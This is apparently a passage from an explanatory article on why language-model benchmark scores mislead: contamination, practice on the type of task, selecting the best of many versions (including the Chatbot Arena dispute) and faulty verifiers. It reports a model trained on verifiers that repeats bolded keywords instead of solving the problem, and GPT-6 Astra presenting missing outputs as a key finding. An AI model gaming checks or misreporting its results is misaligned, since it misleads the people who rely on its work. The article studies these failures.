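On older benchmarks, accuracy fell more consistently as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. This is consistent with contamination, because older questions have had more time to spread into training data. Every model lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases of Spider, while scores on BIRD barely changed. Paraphrase length didn't explain the pattern. When another model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote the Spider paraphrases, accuracy still declined steadily, by 6 to 8 points for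 the three models tested.

However, four benchmarks provide only limited evidence. If age had no effect, the four values would still fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that older benchmarks may also differ from newer ones in difficulty or question style.

One of their examples suggests how style could matter. A Spider question asks for "all distinct countries" of singers above a certain age, and DISTINCT is also the SQL command for removing duplicates. When the paraphrase asked for the "unique countries", the model left out DISTINCT. It may have memorised the original question or just relied on the matching word.

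The results provide little evidence about rankings. o3-mini ranked last of three models on the original questions and first on the most distant paraphrases by Llama 4 Maverick, but the three models were within 0.7 points of each other on the originals and within 1.8 on those paraphrases.

Paraphrasing a problem keeps its original answer, while changing its numbers usually changes the answer. A memorised method can still work with the new numbers because the steps stay the same. Completely new problems, such as those in GSM1k, are a stricter test, but someone has to write them.

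### Practice on the type of task

Developers can reduce contamination by screening their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH-500, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such screening can find copies and close paraphrases, but it leaves in tasks that only resemble the test, so a model can still train on thousands of multiple-choice questions or word problems without seeing a test item.

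Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much such practice affects comparisons. They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices such as adding instructions and questions to the initial training data. To compare the two groups fairly, they accounted for *C*, the amount of computation used in training:

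accuracy = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*₀) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score expected from guessing, and *c*₀ is the point at which models begin to do better than that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average advantage for the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the groups shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks.

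In another experiment, they gave the additional training to only some copies of the older models. These copies gained an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. Training all the copies on the task then removed it. Such training can therefore produce a gap of this size, although the experiment can't show that it was the only difference between the older and newer models.

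Changing the question format helped separate the effects of practice from those of contamination. The usual versions of ARC and HellaSwag use cloze scoring, which does not show the model the answer options. The researchers also presented the same questions in the MMLU format, with lettered options.

| Benchmark | Difference between newer and older models, cloze | Difference, lettered options | Lettered options after equal training |
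|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. If the newer models had memorised the questions and answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats. They were ahead only when they had to choose a letter, which suggests practice with that format. Their advantage on MMLU also disappeared with cloze scoring. Cloze scoring can narrow the gaps between models, as Alzahrani and colleagues found, but that effect should only shrink a 12-point advantage.

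Whether practice makes a score too high depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Someone who reads MMLU as a test of knowledge will overestimate a model that has mainly become better at choosing answer letters. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because solving many word problems is also an ordinary way to learn arithmetic reasoning, and the newer models could solve more of these problems without further training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to athletes' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't regard it as cheating.

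Practice can still change which family of models looks best. Without the additional training, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of computation, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After it, scores in all three families rose with computation in much the same way. The original scores could therefore mislead a company that plans to train a base model for its own task.

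### Rankings after equal preparation

If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving every model the same practice should make rankings on different benchmarks more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on that benchmark's training questions, then compared the rankings before and after training.

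| Comparison | Average Kendall's tau before | Average Kendall's tau after |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Without ties, a tau of 0.52 means 24% of model pairs change order from one benchmark to another, and a tau of 0.76 means 12% do. Preparing the models equally therefore removed about half of the reversals. Unequal practice may also explain some of the disagreement between Ojewale and colleagues' static tests.

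The additional training may have made the models more alike instead of revealing existing differences. To check this, the researchers measured how well the models, before this training, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, which the team expected because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

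The method has several limits. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so differences in size probably account for much of the agreement after training. The team also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in the training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies don't let customers train their models further.

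Equal preparation ranks models by how well they do after training for a task. Someone who uses a model as it is needs to know how well it does now, which an ordinary test measures. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend reporting both.

A functional benchmark doesn't remove the advantage of training on similar problems. New variants of GSM8K questions, like the new questions in GSM1k, are still grade-school word problems, so a model trained on such problems keeps its advantage.

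### Choosing the best of many versions

A score can also be too high because of how a developer chooses which results to publish. Every test result depends partly on luck, so if a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result, that result will usually reflect good luck as well as ability.

Suppose all the versions would get 80% of a very large pool of questions right, and their errors are independent. The table shows the average score, in percent, of the highest-scoring version.

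| Versions tested | Test with 250 questions | Test with 1,319 questions, like GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| 10 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| 27 | 85.1 | 82.2 |

The best of ten versions scores on average 1.54 standard errors above their mean. The standard error on 250 questions is 2.5 points, so picking the best one adds 3.9 points on average. If the versions' results correlate at 0.5, this gain is about 30% smaller.

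In practice, versions also differ in ability, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose the true scores of the ten versions vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 250 questions, if the errors are again independent, the highest-scoring version will average about 85.0%, but its true score will average only 81.9%. With these scores, it will rank above a competitor's only version with a true score of 83%, although the competitor would do better on new questions.

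Luck of this kind would add only about 2 points on GSM8K even with 27 versions, so it can't explain the largest drops on GSM1k, such as Math-Shepherd's 7.2 points. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training to raise one benchmark score may end up with a model that is particularly good at that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k. Developers can also choose the prompt settings that suit their model, and Su and colleagues found that a single character was enough to change the ranking.

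### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented example of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard without fixed questions or reference answers. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties.

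In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and release only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

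The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Training on such data can raise a model's score on similar tests. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts.

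The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about AI, objected that companies can still use the private scores to choose which version to release.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes two of the paper's figures. The first is the share of open models, which the operators put at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement seems to be about definitions. Singh's team estimated 8.9% for fully open-source models and counted open-weight models such as Llama separately. Together the two shares come to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

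A second disputed claim is that private testing can raise a rating by 100 points or more. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that this number comes from drawing random scores from a bell curve, and that its size depends entirely on how widely the scores are assumed to vary. In a simulation with 50 identical submissions, the differences between their ratings were negligible.

The objection to the 100-point figure is reasonable. The best of 20 random scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 53 points. If the ratings of identical versions had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the gain would be about 9 points.

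But companies have little reason to submit identical versions. When the versions differ, selection favours the one that voters like best, which may not be the best at other tasks. The operators acknowledged a related problem with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the public version and changed their rules.

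Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every private result and limiting the number of versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Another solution is to choose the version first and then score it on new votes or questions. On average, the new score would not include the luck that helped that version get chosen. A functional benchmark can provide new questions by generating another snapshot after the version is chosen.

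### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when the questions or the training change. The table applies when the new questions are as hard as the old ones, the harness stays the same, and scores are averages. Otherwise, scores could fall for other reasons, such as larger numbers in the questions or a scoring rule that penalises inconsistent solving. The test should also prevent models from finding the right answer from the options alone.

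| Explanation | Fresh questions of the same type | New variants of the old questions | Equal preparation for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Scores fall, most for models that had memorised answers to questions they can't solve | Scores fall if the correct answers change, but a memorised method may still work | Memorised answers still help on the old questions, but less as models learn to solve more of them unaided |
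| Practice on the type of task | Scores stay about the same, and well-practised models keep their lead | Scores stay about the same, as long as the format doesn't change | Leads due to practice shrink or disappear, and rankings on different benchmarks become more alike |
| Selection of the luckiest version | Scores fall slightly, more for developers who tested many versions on a small test | Scores fall less than on fresh questions, because results on variants of the same question are correlated | A lucky lead shrinks only if the training changes which questions the models get right |

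## How functional benchmarks can mislead

Functional scores can be wrong too. Developers can train a model on the same programs that score it, and a model can learn the steps that solve every variant of a template. Templates and verifiers can also contain mistakes. Even a correct verifier checks only requirements that someone could write as a program, which leaves out much of what people want from a model.

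### Training on the checks

A verifier can check millions of outputs with very little compute, so it is as useful for training as for testing. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward each time its output passes the verifier's check for an instruction. A developer can attach IFEval's 25 types of instruction to thousands of new requests and train on those. The model then practises exactly the types of instruction that IFEval tests, even though no test prompt enters the training data.

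Developers prepare their models for IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many technical reports have a section on improving instruction following. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, combined artificial requests with types of instruction from IFEval.

Pyatkin's team built IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to other instructions. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction. One type allows only words whose length is a prime number, and another requires two statements for every question. The team attached the instructions to unreleased requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each combination made sense. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

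The table shows three small open-weight models before and after the team trained them with verifiers as the reward. Scores are in percent.

| Model | IFEval before | IFBench before | IFEval after | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (intermediate version) | 81.1 | 25.2 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

Before this training, Tülu led Qwen by 6.4 points on IFEval and trailed it by 6.1 on IFBench. Tülu's IFEval lead is about 2.5 standard errors. Qwen's IFBench lead is 1.7 standard errors if the two models' results are uncorrelated and 2.4 if they correlate at 0.5, so the reversal is probably real.

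Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instructions. The drop in scores alone can't establish this, because the team chose challenging instructions for IFBench and, unlike the GSM1k team, didn't check that the old and new tests were equally hard for people. The reversal is better evidence, since extra difficulty that affects both models equally wouldn't change their order.

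The training used IFEval's 25 types of instruction and 29 new ones, with several instructions in each prompt. Tülu's IFBench score rose by 19 points, and its score on instructions about word choice rose from 7% to 48%. Adding more of IFEval's types to the 29 new ones raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. The model therefore seems to learn something more general from varied instructions than how to pass the individual checks.

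Some of the gain may still come from direct practice. The training and test lists both include an instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Both also include an instruction to write palindromes, with one required in training and at least ten in the test. The IFBench verifiers are now public, so developers can train on those too.

The clearest reversal is between the trained versions of Tülu and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which Tülu was made. The team also trained three base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with the same kind of reward and a prompt that told them to reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench. The trained Tülu scored 4.0 points higher on IFEval but 9.5 points lower on IFBench, and both differences exceed two standard errors. Among all six trained models, eight of the 14 untied pairs rank in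 opposite orders on the two benchmarks. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' better results on new instructions to the reasoning.

A model can also score well on these checks while giving poor answers. In one training prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, using at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. An over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the quality of chat answers, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. The trained Qwen base model scored 53.7% on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

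One remedy is to reward answer quality too. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates how well each response answers the request. If a response earned a reward from the verifier, a rating above 7 added 1 to that reward and a lower rating subtracted 0.5. Tülu then scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original result, but lost most of its gain on IFBench, where it scored only 30%. When testing models, the best protection is to keep some types of instruction private and report answer quality next to the verifier's score.

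### Learning the template

Every variant of the template about Sophie's toys has the same solution steps, so a model that has memorised those steps can solve them all.

Pyatkin and colleagues measured how much such learning depends on the values in the slots. For example, when an instruction limited the number of sentences, they used limits between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Tülu consistently scored lower after this training than after training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. The model had learned the range along with the rule, and a developer who has a benchmark's generator can train a model on both.

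If models learn templates, templated benchmarks might be expected to saturate faster than others. Akhtar and colleagues tested this hypothesis on their 60 benchmarks, 14 of which were templated. They measured saturation with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth models:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. The team called saturation high at 0.7 or above, where the gap is at most 0.6 standard errors. The two groups of benchmarks did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10). Templating also had no reliable effect in a regression that accounted for age, size and other properties. The results therefore do not support the hypothesis or the hope that templates keep a benchmark useful for longer.

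However, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and with groups of 14 and 46, the shares of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Saturation is also only an indirect sign of template learning, since the top models may be tied on a benchmark because they have all mastered the task.

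Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and harder content over surface variety, so a templated benchmark would need new solution steps, not just new numbers. A video game's sequel is a similar test. The card game Slay the Spire deals new cards in each run but keeps the same rules, and it is nearly a decade old, so models have a lot of knowledge about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original game's hardest level and 35% at the hardest level of a sequel released this year. The sequel's hardest level is easier, and top human players also win more often there, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much familiarity helped. But the sequel result makes it unlikely that Astra's success in the original came only from knowledge of that game.

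A benchmark's developers could check for template learning by publishing half of their templates and keeping the rest private. If the halves are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public half has probably learned those templates. The check needs many templates, though. With 50 in each half and the precision that Enevoldsen and colleagues measured, the difference between a single model's scores on the two halves would have to be at least about 9 points to be significant.

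### Faulty questions and faulty verifiers

A faulty question affects a model's score more when it is used as a template. The ambiguous die question that Enevoldsen's team reworded could lower a model's score by less than 0.1 points as one of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, but by one point as one of 100 templates.

Templates also inherit mistakes from the questions they are based on. Researchers had found errors and ambiguities in GSM8K, and Enevoldsen and colleagues note that two other multilingual versions, MGSM-Pro and mGSM-Symbolic, don't correct them. They checked their own English templates before translating them, to keep mistakes from spreading to 14 more languages, and native speakers corrected the faulty translations. Reviewing the questions where Claude Opus 4.8's answer differs from the reference answer is a good way to find unclear ones, but it misses any template where both give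 the same wrong answer.

Language models often write invalid benchmark questions. For *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models generated 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The researchers discarded about 11% because they were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer or broke another rule. The discarded share ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model.

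Zheng and colleagues also found that models that wrote more invalid questions tended to write questions that separated strong from weak models less well (a correlation of −0.62). That figure is based on only six question-writing models, so it could be due to chance. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, the correlation is only about −0.15.

Verifiers can be faulty even when the questions are clear. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions, for example, or check for a feature that nobody asked for. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflect how much a model was trained on the benchmark's software projects, rather than its general coding ability.

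Such faults matter most when comparing the strongest models. Once these models solve nearly all the sound tasks, the faulty tasks account for much of the remaining difference in their scores. A model may then lead because it remembers details of the original fix that the tests happen to require. The experiment by Mahmud and colleagues with rewritten code is less vulnerable because it used the same tests for the original and rewritten versions.

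A verifier can reverse a ranking if it makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's. For example, if it wrongly rejects 10% of model V's correct outputs and 2% of model W's, and never accepts a wrong one, it can rank W above V even when V produces slightly more correct outputs.

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 2% |
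| Measured score | 72.0% | 74.5% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are correct | 29% | 6% |

V is 4 points better but appears 2.5 points worse. If the verifier wrongly rejected 10% of both models' correct outputs, V would stay ahead, 72.0% to 68.4%. In general, if a model's true score is *t* and the verifier wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct outputs, the measured score is *t*(1 − *f*). With the error rates in the table, V appears worse unless its true score is at least 1.089 (0.98/0.90) times W's. If W's true score is 76%, V's must be at least 82.8%.

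Error rates can differ this much when models have different habits. On CL-IFEval, for example, opening lines and formatting probably lowered Mistral's score more than Aya-23's under strict scoring.

People can correct the scores by checking a sample of the rejected outputs. In the example, 100 rejected outputs from each model would contain about 29 correct ones for V and 6 for W. Counting the same share of all rejected outputs as correct gives estimated scores of 80% for V and 76% for W. The sampling adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to the difference between the models, which is small enough to detect V's 4-point lead. Real verifiers also accept some wrong outputs, as the original HumanEval tests did, so the check should include a sample of accepted outputs.

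### Work that is hard to check

Most instructions in IFEval and IFBench concern the form of a response and apply to the whole response. The benchmark in *LIFT* (2026) adds instructions about content and about particular parts of a response. It is much harder to write a program that checks other requirements, such as whether an experiment answers its intended question.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on such requirements by giving them tasks from its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart describe tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research, and experiment design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help.

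*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of an employee's requirements that their work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The paper stresses that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements.

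One of the failures would be hard for a program to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and that the report's figures matched the data without detecting that this finding was wrong.

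In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but none of the six models met the standard for employees.

A small test of one organisation's work is better at revealing such shortcomings than at ranking models. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, a 10-point lead would be statistically significant only if the task-by-task differences between the two models had a standard deviation below about 15 points. With a single attempt at each task, luck can make those differences larger.

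A combined index can also hide differences between models on its individual benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and had the highest mathematics score on record, but trailed by 3 points in software engineering.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results are similarly uneven on a larger collection of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak in software engineering, so which model is better depends on the kind of work.

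Human grading can also set a stricter standard than the share of requirements met. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's and count it as successful only if it is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best model at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5%.

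Grading by hand takes far more effort than running a verifier, so it suits the last stage of choosing a model. A company can use automatic tests to narrow the choice to two or three models, then have its own staff grade the models' work on a few dozen typical tasks without knowing which model produced it.
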